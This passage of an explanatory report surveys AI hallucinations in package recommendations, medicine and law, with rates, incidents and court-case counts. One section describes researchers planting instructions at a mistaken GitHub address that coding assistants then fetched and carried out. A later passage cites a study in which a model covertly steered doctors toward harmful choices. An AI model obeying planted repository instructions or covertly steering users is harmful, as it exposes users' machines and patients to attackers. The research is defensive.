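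Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest per answer. Its rate per answer is low partly because it declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, and an empty answer cannot contain an invented package. If these answers are excluded for every model, its rate per answer rises to about 3.1%, which is the third lowest. Someone who reviews lists of packages needs the rate per mention, while the rate per answer is more useful for estimating how many answers will need fixing.

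All five models also invented packages less often in reply to Stack Overflow questions (2.3% to 3.1% of the packages mentioned) than in reply to prompts written by a model (4.8% to 5.4%). Churilov suggests that tests based on curated questions understate the problem in real use. This may be so, but the model-written prompts came from descriptions of individual packages, so they may call for specialised packages more often than programmers do, and the lower figures could be closer to everyday use.

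Every model also did worse on prompts about packages and questions that were popular in 2023 than on those from earlier years. Training cutoffs could explain this in the original study, but they are a less likely explanation for models released two years later, which were probably trained on plenty of text from 2023. The cause may be that less has been written about the newer packages.

### Why the published rates fell

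Earlier versions of Churilov's study gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and a list of 127 names that all five models invented. The abstract of Churilov's October 2026 talk still has these figures. The new rates are about a fifth lower because Churilov checked the same answers more carefully.

The earlier versions compared names with lists of packages from 2025, so they counted any package created after those lists as an invention. Version 4 checks names against the live registries, using two different methods for each registry. A name counts as absent only if both methods fail to find it in two rounds of checks at least 12 hours apart. If a package exists, its name counts as an invention only if someone created the package after the model named it.

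The largest correction concerned import statements, where the earlier versions had counted correct code as wrong if a module's name differed from its package's name. They had counted 1,394 names as inventions by Claude Haiku 4.5. Of these, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were packages that already existed, and 44 were names no registry would accept. Another 12 were uncertain or spelling variants, which left 1,098.

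The measured rate of invented packages can depend heavily on what is counted. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that eight models invented 24.7% of the packages they named for Python. The figure rose to 32.3% when the count did not exclude modules in Python's standard library, which come with the language and need no installation.

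### How far the comparison goes

The five rates lie between the best result from 2024 (3.59%) and that year's commercial average (5.2%). DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, is in the middle of the group. Churilov concludes that the gap between leading open and commercial models has closed, and suggests that developers now use similar training methods and have perhaps already made most of the gains available from cleaner data. The study did not test either explanation.

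The comparison with 2024 is only approximate. Churilov says the extraction follows the original study, but it takes package names from import statements, which Spracklen and colleagues avoided, and does not ask the models for lists of packages. A difference of a percentage point between the two studies therefore means little.

The same problem affects the comparison between programming languages. In 2024, models invented more packages for JavaScript than for Python, but all five newer models invented more for Python. Churilov used a table of about 1,157 common Python modules whose names differ from their packages to exclude them from the count, but rarer ones still count as inventions. JavaScript import statements normally use the package's own name, so they cause fewer such errors. Registry size may also contribute. npm has about 4.2 million packages and PyPI about 857,000, so a made-up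 name is more likely to exist on npm by coincidence.

The study's measured rates could be too low. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training. The study also missed packages that an answer listed in a requirements file or installed with less common tools. If an attacker had registered an invented name before April 2026, the study counted the malicious package as real.

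The study tested models that answered from memory. An agent that searches the web or checks the package registry first could avoid many of these errors. All five models are older than Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so their rates should not be applied to the newest systems. Small open models remain much worse than any of the five. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model invented 48% of the packages it named. Developers who run a small model on their own computer, for privacy or to save money, could still see rates like those of 2024.

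### The names that all five models invent

Together, the five models invented 2,282 different package names. All five invented the same 104, of which 88 were for PyPI and 16 for npm. These 104 make up less than 5% of the names but 42% of all mentions of invented packages (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models at once.

Over half of the shared names differ by a single character from the name of a real package. Churilov suggests that tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name or by its module's name, and that every company's training data includes those tutorials. Models may also extend a real naming convention too far. For example, some modules in the JavaScript framework Ember have names that look like those of separate packages, but the modules are available only as part of Ember.

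Nobody can register all 104 names. Four of the npm names begin with an organisation's prefix, and only that organisation can publish under it. PyPI also prohibits some names and treats certain spellings as identical. PyPI's security team and the security company Socket reviewed the earlier, longer list and found that outsiders could register 41 of its PyPI names and 12 of its npm names. They have not published a count for the corrected list.

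### What became of the invented names

Churilov had sent the list to PyPI and Socket privately, but published it by mistake a day later, on April 30, 2026. It stayed online until November 7. The mistake made it possible to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. If it does, the published names should have been registered more often than similar unpublished ones.

Churilov found no higher registration rate among the published names than among unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented. Churilov matched the two groups by length and by how often the names came up. People had registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a registration rate 6.9 percentage points lower for the published names to one 2.5 points higher.

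The experiment does not establish that publishing such lists is safe. With groups of this size, it could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. Few people seem to have noticed the list, since the archive that contained it had 20 downloads and one person made a public copy of the project. Attackers who knew about the list might have behaved differently.

Of all 2,282 invented names, people registered 25 (1.1%) within about six months. Their motives are mostly unknown:

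| What someone registered | Number |
|---|---|
| Package whose files Churilov did not inspect | 22 |
| Package with malware, which npm removed | 1 |
| Empty package that its publisher described as a reservation | 1 |
| Package with no code in it | 1 |

Security researchers sometimes register names to keep attackers from using them, and other developers may pick a name because it is obvious for their project. The study didn't measure, for comparison, how often people register equally plausible names that no model has invented, so the 1.1% can't show that hallucinations caused any of the registrations.

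About 4.4% of the package mentions in the study were invented, which allows a rough estimate of the risk. If all the invented names came up equally often and only the one confirmed case was malicious, about one mention in 50,000 would have pointed to malware by November. If the 22 uninspected packages were malicious too, it would be about one in 2,300. A large company's agents could mention that many packages in a short time. The true figure depends heavily on which names attackers choose, since some come up far more often than others.

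Models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI. npm had put its own placeholder under each of its 13 names, which should prevent an attacker from reusing them. The ten PyPI packages are gone, and Churilov does not say whether PyPI would let someone take those names again. This does not show that the original attackers got the names from a model, because typosquatters also use names that closely resemble those of popular packages.

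### The right project at the wrong address

Agents download many things besides packages. GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, identifies each project by its owner and its name, but people usually remember only the name. When someone tells a coding assistant to download a project by name, the assistant has to supply the owner. If it guesses, it may use an address that doesn't exist, even though the project does.

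In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They first asked six models without search tools for the command to download each of 15 projects, 100 times per model. For ten popular projects from 2025, the models gave the wrong owner 92.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six, was wrong 72.3% of the time. For five well-known projects created between 2013 and 2018, the average error rate was 0.9%.

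The researchers attribute the difference to training data, since many of the newer projects did not exist when the models' training ended. Fame probably plays a part too. Each of the five older projects had over 180,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, while most of the newer ones had fewer than 30,000. The test can't separate the effects of age and fame, and it provides little evidence about old but obscure projects.

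An attacker cannot always claim a wrong address, because many of the owners the models named were real people or companies with no connection to the project. But in 27% of the answers about newer projects, anyone could have registered the owner's name.

Web search prevented most of the errors. Spira and colleagues tested three models in the coding assistant Cursor CLI with different wordings of the request. The assistant had the right address in 93.4% of the runs where it searched before downloading, but was wrong in 99.1% of the runs where it did not. It skipped the search in about a third of all runs, even though the tool was available.

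Whether the system searched depended on the model and on small changes in wording. When told to download a project, Gemini 3 Flash searched 99% of the time and had the wrong address in 12% of runs. When asked to print the download command, it searched only 2% of the time and was wrong in 98% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, was more likely to search when asked for the command. With a simple instruction to download one of the ten newer projects, Sonnet was wrong in 71.5% of runs on average, while Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors in 155 runs. For one project, searching was not enough. All three models got its address wrong about half the time because other projects had similar names.

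To see what an attacker could achieve, Spira and colleagues registered one of the wrong addresses and placed test instructions there. They then asked six coding assistants to download the real project. The assistants fetched the planted project and carried out the instructions in 20% to 65% of trials, depending on the assistant and the test. In some tests, this meant running a program on the user's computer. An attacker could have used this to steal data or take control of the machine. The researchers told the companies concerned before publishing the results.

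They found a similar problem in OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people can extend with add-ons called skills. In 127 of 140 trials (90.7%), the assistant changed the name of a real skill into one that nobody had registered. The researchers had chosen 14 skills whose names seemed likely to cause confusion, from a marketplace of more than 56,000, so this rate isn't an estimate for skills in general.

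The models that Spira and colleagues tested are from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may search more consistently.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

The best-documented case of an invented package spreading by itself is `react-codeshift`. In October 2025, somebody added 47 skills written by a language model to a public GitHub project, apparently without human review. At least two of them contained instructions for agents to run this npm package, which had never existed. Its name seems to combine the names of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced the name to 237 GitHub projects by January 2026.

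The invented name in all 237 projects comes from a single file that people copied. About 100 of the projects were copies of the first, one user had put the file into more than 30 projects, and someone had translated it into Japanese. Any agent that loaded one of these files received the invented name as an instruction, with no sign that a model had made it up.

Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered the name on January 14, 2026, so that an attacker couldn't. The package was empty and harmed nobody. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for a new package because automated scanners and mirror sites download everything. Such downloads usually stop after a day, but this package kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen concludes that agents were following the instructions. This is plausible, although the statistics would look the same if a person had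 copied the command from the file.

Churchill describes a closer call at the software company Softjourn. An engineer was about to install a package that a coding agent had recommended. The company required staff to check such recommendations by hand, and the engineer found that the project was only a few days old and had almost no downloads. According to Churchill, the agent had made up the name, and an attacker had already registered it and filled the package with malware. If this is accurate, it is the sequence of events that researchers had warned about. But the report is second-hand, and an attacker could also have created the package first and promoted it until the agent found it.

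Reports of actual attacks are harder to link to hallucinations. In October 2025, Koi Security described a campaign it called PhantomRaven, with 126 malicious npm packages and more than 86,000 downloads. It said the attacker had chosen names that models tend to invent. Several of the names resemble a real package's name without the usual prefix, a mistake that either a model or a person might make. Koi Security did not report testing whether any model recommended the names. It also said some developers had installed the packages on an AI's advice, but gave no evidence of how those developers had found them.

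There is some doubt about whether PhantomRaven was an attack. Endor Labs, another security company, found 88 more packages from the same source and then heard from their author. It later softened its report, in which it says the packages do not appear to have taken any real secrets. According to an update quoted by longform.social, the author was allegedly a security researcher known in the community. Koi had described the earlier packages as stealing passwords and access keys, so the two companies' accounts are difficult to reconcile.

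A campaign in August 2026 was more clearly malicious, but its connection to hallucination is even weaker. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* used the word "slopsquatting" in its title, but its text said the names appeared to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. The Hacker News (2026) repeated that description. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* found that many of the names combined a few recurring terms with other words, which suggests that the attacker generated them with a simple program. None of the three reported that a model had suggested any of the packages.

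Models can also recommend malware without inventing a package name. In January 2025, the AI summary at the top of Google's search results suggested a malicious npm package that imitated the legitimate `async-mutex`, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The malicious package existed, so looking up its name in the registry would not have revealed the problem.

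## What happens when the invented thing is a disease, a drug or a finding?

Models often treat invented diseases, drugs and test results as real, and some of these errors could change a patient's treatment. Nobody appears to have published a case in which such an error harmed a patient, perhaps partly because the harm would be hard to trace. A developer can check a software package's name against a registry, but nobody keeps a complete list of diseases or clinical signs, and doctors describe new ones every year. A doctor who acts on a false entry in a patient's notes may also never learn that a model made it up.

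Some studies of medical AI count errors in a text, while others count only the errors that someone judged capable of causing harm. Hardly any examine whether an error affected a doctor's decision.

### One false detail per case

In August 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published an experiment with 300 short patient cases designed by doctors, each containing one invented disease, sign or test. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two of the inventions, a lab test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign".

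The researchers gave the cases to six models. According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), they counted an answer as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. An answer passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged the detail as possibly wrong or left it out.

With no safeguards, the six models failed in 66% of cases on average. A distilled (smaller, derived) version of DeepSeek did worst, at over 80%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, at 53%. (The published range is 50% to 82.7%, so its lower end doesn't quite match GPT-4o's figure.)

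In a second round, the researchers added one line warning the model that the information might be inaccurate. The average rate fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's fell to 23%. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* quotes one of the researchers as saying the warning cut errors "nearly in half", but the average fell by only a third.

Lowering the temperature setting, which makes the model pick the most likely tokens more often, had no real effect. This makes sense if the most likely answer already accepts the invented term, because a lower temperature would then only make the model give that answer more consistently.

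The researchers supplied every invented detail, so the experiment measures only whether models accept them. In a hospital, a typing error or a misheard symptom could introduce a false detail in the same way. But no patient or doctor took part, and the scoring doesn't distinguish an answer that repeats "serum neurostatin" in passing from one that recommends a drug because of it.

All six models are now old, and some newer ones do much better on a simpler task. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, published in July 2026, asked 57 models to assign 200 invented microbe species to groups, or to answer "NA" if they did not know the species. GPT-5 accepted 2.5% of the invented species and GPT-5-nano 0.5%, while the small Llama 3.2 3B accepted 92%. However, the instructions told the models they could decline, and a bare species name is easier to question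 than one strange test result in an otherwise ordinary case.

In February 2026, Omar's team tested models under conditions closer to those in a hospital. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes how the team took real discharge summaries, the documents a hospital writes when a patient leaves, and added one false recommendation to each. One summary told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several of the nine models accepted this as ordinary guidance. Checking whether the recommended item exists would not have caught the error, because milk is real. The style of the text may have contributed to the error. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, Omar told *Nature* that hallucination rates rise when a text looks as if a doctor wrote it. An invented drug may therefore be more likely to be accepted in a tidy medical record than in a patient's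 question.

### Which inventions could change treatment

Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, tried to separate harmless inventions from dangerous ones. In May and June 2026, they put 100 questions about orthodontics, the straightening of teeth, to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3. Forty-five of the questions contained something that does not exist. They then sorted the errors by what a clinician who believed them might do:

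| Possible consequence | Example | Share of 500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| A different treatment | Detailed description of a nonexistent treatment protocol | 13.0% |
| Wasted time or money | Specifications of a brace that nobody makes | 19.6% |
| Trouble checking the answer | A reference that cannot be found | 84.0% |
| Any of these | | 89.8% |

An answer can be counted in more than one row. The overall figure is so high mainly because the researchers counted every answer with at least one unverified reference, even if the lookup had failed for technical reasons. Without the failed lookups, the overall figure is 74.2%.

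It would be easy to conclude from the first row that dangerous inventions are fairly rare, but the 13% depends heavily on the mix of questions. Only some of the invented things were treatment protocols or similar items that could count as dangerous under the researchers' rules. The models wrote 65 substantial answers about those, and 57 of them expressed no doubt at all. A test with more questions about invented protocols would probably have produced a much higher figure. (A program looked for signs of doubt by matching phrases, so it could have misjudged an answer that rejected the protocol in other words.)

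The rules also limit what the study can show about models inventing things unprompted. Errors that could change treatment appeared in 26.7% of answers to questions with an invented item and 1.8% of answers to the rest. But the researchers could record an invented protocol only when the question contained something invented, so they would have missed any protocol that a model made up in answer to the other questions.

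The five models made dangerous errors at similar rates, from 10% to 16%, and tended to make them on the same questions, so a second model might be a weak check on the first. Allaf and Ozcan defined the severity levels themselves, after their main analysis, and no clinician acted on any of the answers.

### A disease planted on the web

In these experiments, the question already contained the invented item. With bixonimania, a nonexistent disease, people could describe their symptoms to a chatbot and be given the disease's name in the answer.

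Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented the condition with colleagues to see whether language models would filter it out. They described it as causing sore, itchy eyes and discoloured eyelids, and attributed it to blue light from screens. In early 2024, the team published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers put online before peer review. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts the case, drawing on an April 2026 report in *Nature*.

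The team made the hoax obvious to anyone who read the papers. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". The papers thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one said "This entire paper is made up." The abstracts looked more respectable. *Bixonimania* (2024) describes a randomised trial with 50 participants, some of whom supposedly spent twelve hours a day under blue light for four weeks. But the wavelengths it gives for the blue light, 500 to 700 nanometres, run from green to red.

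In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called the invented disease bixonimania "indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of the chatbots' answers were to questions that mentioned discoloured eyelids and blue light but didn't name the disease.

Bixonimania is a case of absorption rather than spontaneous invention, because its name, symptoms and cause were all on the web before any chatbot repeated them. A search for it found two scientific-looking papers, whereas a search for a disease a model had made up would usually find nothing.

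Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show students how material from the web gets into a model's training data. But the first answers came so soon after the posts that at least some of the chatbots probably found the papers through web search. Search normally helps a model detect that something does not exist, but here it may have introduced the error. Someone would have had to open the papers or check an expert-maintained list of diseases to catch it.

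The hoax also fooled people. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes, cited the fake research as genuine. The peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published the study in November 2024. *Cureus* retracted it in March 2026, and the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on April 10, nearly two years after posting it. The researchers could have found the preprints through a chatbot or an ordinary search, but either way they seem not to have read them closely.

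The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes the case in its monitor of AI incidents. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) says the chatbots misled users. It is not known whether any of them changed their treatment. Someone with an eye infection could have blamed a screen and put off seeing a doctor, but there is no report of this. The clearest known consequence is the retracted article, which affected the scientific record rather than a patient's care.

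### A part of the brain that does not exist

In May 2024, Google researchers published a paper on Med-Gemini, a family of medical models. In one of its examples, the model reported an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" on a head scan. An infarct is an area of tissue that has died for lack of blood, but the basilar ganglia do not exist. The name mixes up the basal ganglia, which help to control movement, with the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem. Tangermann points out in *Heads, Shoulders, Knees, and Basilar Ganglia* that more than a year passed before anyone caught the error.

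The neurologist Bryan Moore eventually spotted the error and told Google. According to InsideHook's *Google’s Medical AI Hallucinated a Nonexistent Part of the Brain*, Google first corrected its blog post without comment. It later added a note saying that "basilar" is a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model had learned from its training data, and that the meaning of the report was unchanged. The research paper kept the error. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164* notes that Google also called the error a typo.

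If Google's explanation is right, the model learned the term from careless human reports rather than inventing it. Google is probably also right that a radiologist would understand the phrase, because the basilar artery runs along the middle of the brainstem, so "left" fits only the basal ganglia. But a program that replaced the unknown term with the nearest known one could substitute the artery. According to a report from The Verge in the AI Incident Database, doctors typically treat strokes in the two places very differently. The scan was an example in a paper, so no treatment depended on it.

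More often, an invented finding is a real condition that isn't in the picture. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models on chest X-rays and searched their answers for keywords to detect hallucinations. By this measure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash both had hallucination rates of about 71%. A language model then rated how serious the errors were. Depending on the model tested, between 36.4% and 80.2% of answers contained at least one error rated as having a direct clinical impact. In a sample, 97.1% of the judge's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose test because one level can decide whether an error counts as severe.

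### Words that nobody spoke

An AI scribe usually transcribes a consultation with speech recognition software, then uses a language model to turn the transcript into a medical note. If the speech recognition software invents a drug, the language model receives it as something the doctor or patient said.

The best-known evidence concerns Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection on aphasia, a disorder of speech and language. According to the summary in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were nowhere in the audio. The researchers considered 38% of these inventions harmful, or about 50 clips' worth, because they included things like violent statements or false claims of authority. One invention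 was a medication that does not exist.

The 38% is a judgement about the text. None of the transcripts guided anyone's treatment.

Like a language model, Whisper writes one token at a time, and it can keep writing when nobody is speaking. Koenecke and colleagues found more hallucinations in recordings with long pauses. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. Most consultations have silences, for example while the doctor examines the patient. But in the experiment Whisper often produced repeated acknowledgements, subtitle-style phrases or applause markers, so the 40.3% is a poor guide to how often a silence would produce a drug name.

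Replacing Whisper may not remove the problem, because developers have trained other speech models, such as Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts. Those models could learn text that Whisper invented as if it were correct.

### Errors per note

Audits of complete AI scribes have found more frequent problems, though most count errors of every kind. In a 2025 study of five scribes led by Taylor Anderson of Oregon Health & Science University, the notes contained an average of 3.0 errors per case with the potential for moderate to severe harm, The Hospitalist reports. Here too, the researchers judged the potential for harm rather than observing actual harm.

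Humans also make mistakes in notes. HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) covers a study for the US Veterans Health Administration in which 11 AI scribes and 18 people wrote notes on the same five standardised cases. Thirty human raters gave the AI notes lower scores. But quality scores also reflect how complete and well organised a note is, so we can't tell from them how many of the problems were inventions.

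In Canada, Ontario's auditor found that an AI scribe had put invented details in patients' notes. *Ontario Auditor*, a news article on the finding, estimates that a tool with 97% accuracy on speech would make about one error a day for a doctor with 30 appointments. The estimate applies the 3% error rate to appointments, but developers usually measure speech recognition accuracy per word. At 3% per word, a 1,500-word consultation would have about 45 wrong words, most of them probably trivial.

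Auditors also disagree about what counts as an invention. Suppose a patient says she injects insulin before meals, and the note lists diabetes, which nobody mentioned. A strict auditor would count this as a hallucination, but most doctors would call it a reasonable inference. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that earlier studies typically ignored this difference. One of the studies it cites found hallucination rates of 15% to 35% in clinical notes, depending on the model and the task, but some of those hallucinations may have been correct inferences. An invented drug is a clearer case, because a drug that does not exist cannot be correctly inferred from a conversation.

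### Prescriptions and codes

Some medical documents lead more directly to an action than a note does. A pharmacist who works from a model's reading of a prescription may hand over whatever the model says is on it. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested recent models on outpatient prescriptions from India and counted the entries that each model made up. Its totals come to these averages per reading:

| Model | Invented medication entries | Other invented clinical entries | Invented non-clinical entries | All |
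|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 1.00 | 1.32 | 0.64 | 2.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 1.39 | 0.79 | 3.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.92 | 1.49 | 1.28 | 3.69 |

All three models made up about one medication entry per prescription on average. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 made up fewer entries than any of them in every category. An invented entry could be a nonexistent drug, or a real drug or dose that the doctor never wrote. The averages may hide a few very bad readings. No pharmacist filled any of these prescriptions, so the figures only count errors in text, but an error in a prescription could quickly matter.

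Some invented codes have mostly administrative consequences. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* (2026) had GPT-5 read surgeons' reports on brain tumour operations and list the standard codes for what the surgeons had done. Nonexistent codes appeared in 6.2% of the reports and misused real codes in 13%. But there were slightly more nonexistent codes in total (18.8 per 100 reports, against 15.6), because each affected report contained about three of them on average. The operation is over by the time anyone codes it, so such an error is more likely to affect a bill or the hospital's statistics than the patient.

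Codes for symptoms can matter more, because doctors enter them into programs that suggest possible genetic diseases. In *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, a 2025 study, GPT-4o looked at pictures of 27 patients and listed 117 terms that were supposed to come from a standard catalogue of disease signs. Forty of them (34.2%) were not in the catalogue, which makes them easy to reject. GPT-4o also gave 67 wrong identification numbers, which are riskier because a wrong number may belong to a different sign. A program would then accept it and could suggest the wrong disease.

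### When someone has to choose

A September 2026 study from Mount Sinai came closer to treatment by asking models to choose what to do. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that 20 models made potentially harmful choices 16.6% of the time when they received prepared clinical instructions. A brief safety reminder lowered the rate to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. As with the warning in Omar's experiment, most of the errors remained. The study did not measure patient outcomes.

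A doctor usually reviews a model's choice before it affects a patient, and may notice that a drug does not exist. No published study appears to have measured how often doctors do so. The nearest evidence comes from deliberately wrong advice. Barrit, Salvagno, Corriero and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, found that 225 physicians made harmful decisions 49% of the time when a model secretly steered them towards such decisions, against 2% when it steered them towards correct ones. Doctors might do better with an invented drug because no pharmacy could supply it.

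## What happens when courts, police and governments rely on invented sources?

Courts publish their reasons, so an invented source is easier to trace through a lawsuit than an invented drug is through a hospital. Someone first submits the source, perhaps in a lawyer's brief or a police report. The decision-maker may then believe it, and it may change the decision. In most recorded cases, the source got no further than submission, because a judge or an opposing lawyer looked for it and found nothing. In a few, judges signed orders that relied on invented material. It is much harder to show that a decision would have been different without it.

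### More than two thousand court cases

Lawyers in many countries support their arguments with precedents, which are earlier decisions on similar points of law. An invented precedent usually has a plausible name, court and year. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000.

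Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. The list also includes a few cases in which the court did not confirm that anyone had used AI. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By November 23, 2026, it had 2,334. Charlotin nevertheless thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered" (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

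Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 US cases that were in the database in October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. Cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026. The database records a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases involving lawyers.

Matthew Lee, a London barrister, keeps a separate list for the United Kingdom. It had 76 entries in early September (Lee, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026), 100 by October 28 (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026) and 101 by November 3 (Bot Mutiny, *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child*, 2026). About 64% of the first 100 entries involved people representing themselves, 18% involved lawyers, and the rest were mixed or unclear.

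Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that no judge had given. In another, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a mother into the "most tear-jerking" victim's statement it could. The Court of Appeal condemned this, but the officer had asked for emotional language, not an invented fact.

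The Bureau's count of 25 and Lee's count of 101 measure different things. Lee's list covers the whole United Kingdom, goes back before 2026 and includes many tribunal cases, while the Bureau's also includes AI problems other than false citations.

### What the counts leave out

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin has recorded 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

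That may be right, but the figures for recent quarters are probably incomplete. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but in mid-December 2025 the database had only 690. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin must have found most of the other 254 later. The fall from the first quarter to the third is only 86 cases, so late additions could shrink or even reverse it.

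A count of cases also cannot give a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. People representing themselves make up a large share of the cases, but this does not show that they make this mistake more often than lawyers. They might use AI more, or judges might check their citations more carefully.

The biggest gap in these lists is cases where judges believed invented sources. A case is listed only if a court notices the problem and writes about it, so an invented precedent that a judge accepts and nobody appeals goes unrecorded. The lists would therefore contain mostly failed submissions even if judges often believed invented sources. Lee suspects that the known cases are the "tip of the iceberg", since many lower courts never publish their decisions.

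It is often unclear whether AI was responsible. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who submitted hallucinations had most often used chatbots. But in 466 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers, Charlotin's database lists the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

*State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on December 4, 2026, shows how hard it can be to tell where an invented citation came from. The court found two nonexistent cases in a brief for a criminal appeal. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly and could not explain their origin, but she said that nobody had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court removed the citations and the arguments that went with them and referred her for possible discipline, but it did not decide how the citations had got into the brief.

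An online tracker of AI incidents listed the case anyway and named generative AI as the system responsible, although its own rules exclude false citations of unknown origin. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), which spotted the mistake, also points out that the lawyer's denial doesn't prove that AI wasn't used. People made citation errors long before chatbots existed, but they more typically mistype a page number than cite two cases that nobody can find.

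### How often legal tools make errors

The best-known tests of how often legal tools make these errors are old. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked general-purpose models specific questions about randomly chosen US federal cases, such as who wrote the opinion. GPT-4 hallucinated in 58% of its answers and Llama 2 in 88%. The models also often accepted false premises in the questions, such as when asked why a judge had dissented from a decision that the judge had in fact supported.

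Companies that sell legal research tools connect their models to databases of real cases, which should prevent many hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested three of these products and found that they hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, a range that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites. GPT-4 without such a database hallucinated in 43%.

Magesh and colleagues counted an answer towards those percentages if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support what it said, so the figures cover more than invented cases. One product described a rule on abortion as current law although the Supreme Court had overruled the precedent behind it. A lawyer who looked up the precedent would have found a real case. The products had probably replaced some invented cases with misused real ones, which are harder to catch.

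*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) reports a more recent experiment in which 127 law students did typical legal work with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI (a tool that searches legal sources) or without AI. Using o1-preview led to more hallucinations in the students' work than using no AI, while using Vincent AI led to about the same number. This suggests that a good connection to real sources can bring the rate down to roughly the human level, at least for students.

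None of these studies covers current models. Their results are consistent with Charlotin's view that better tools produce fewer fabrications, but they can't confirm that better tools caused the fall in court cases.

### The lawyer's duty to check

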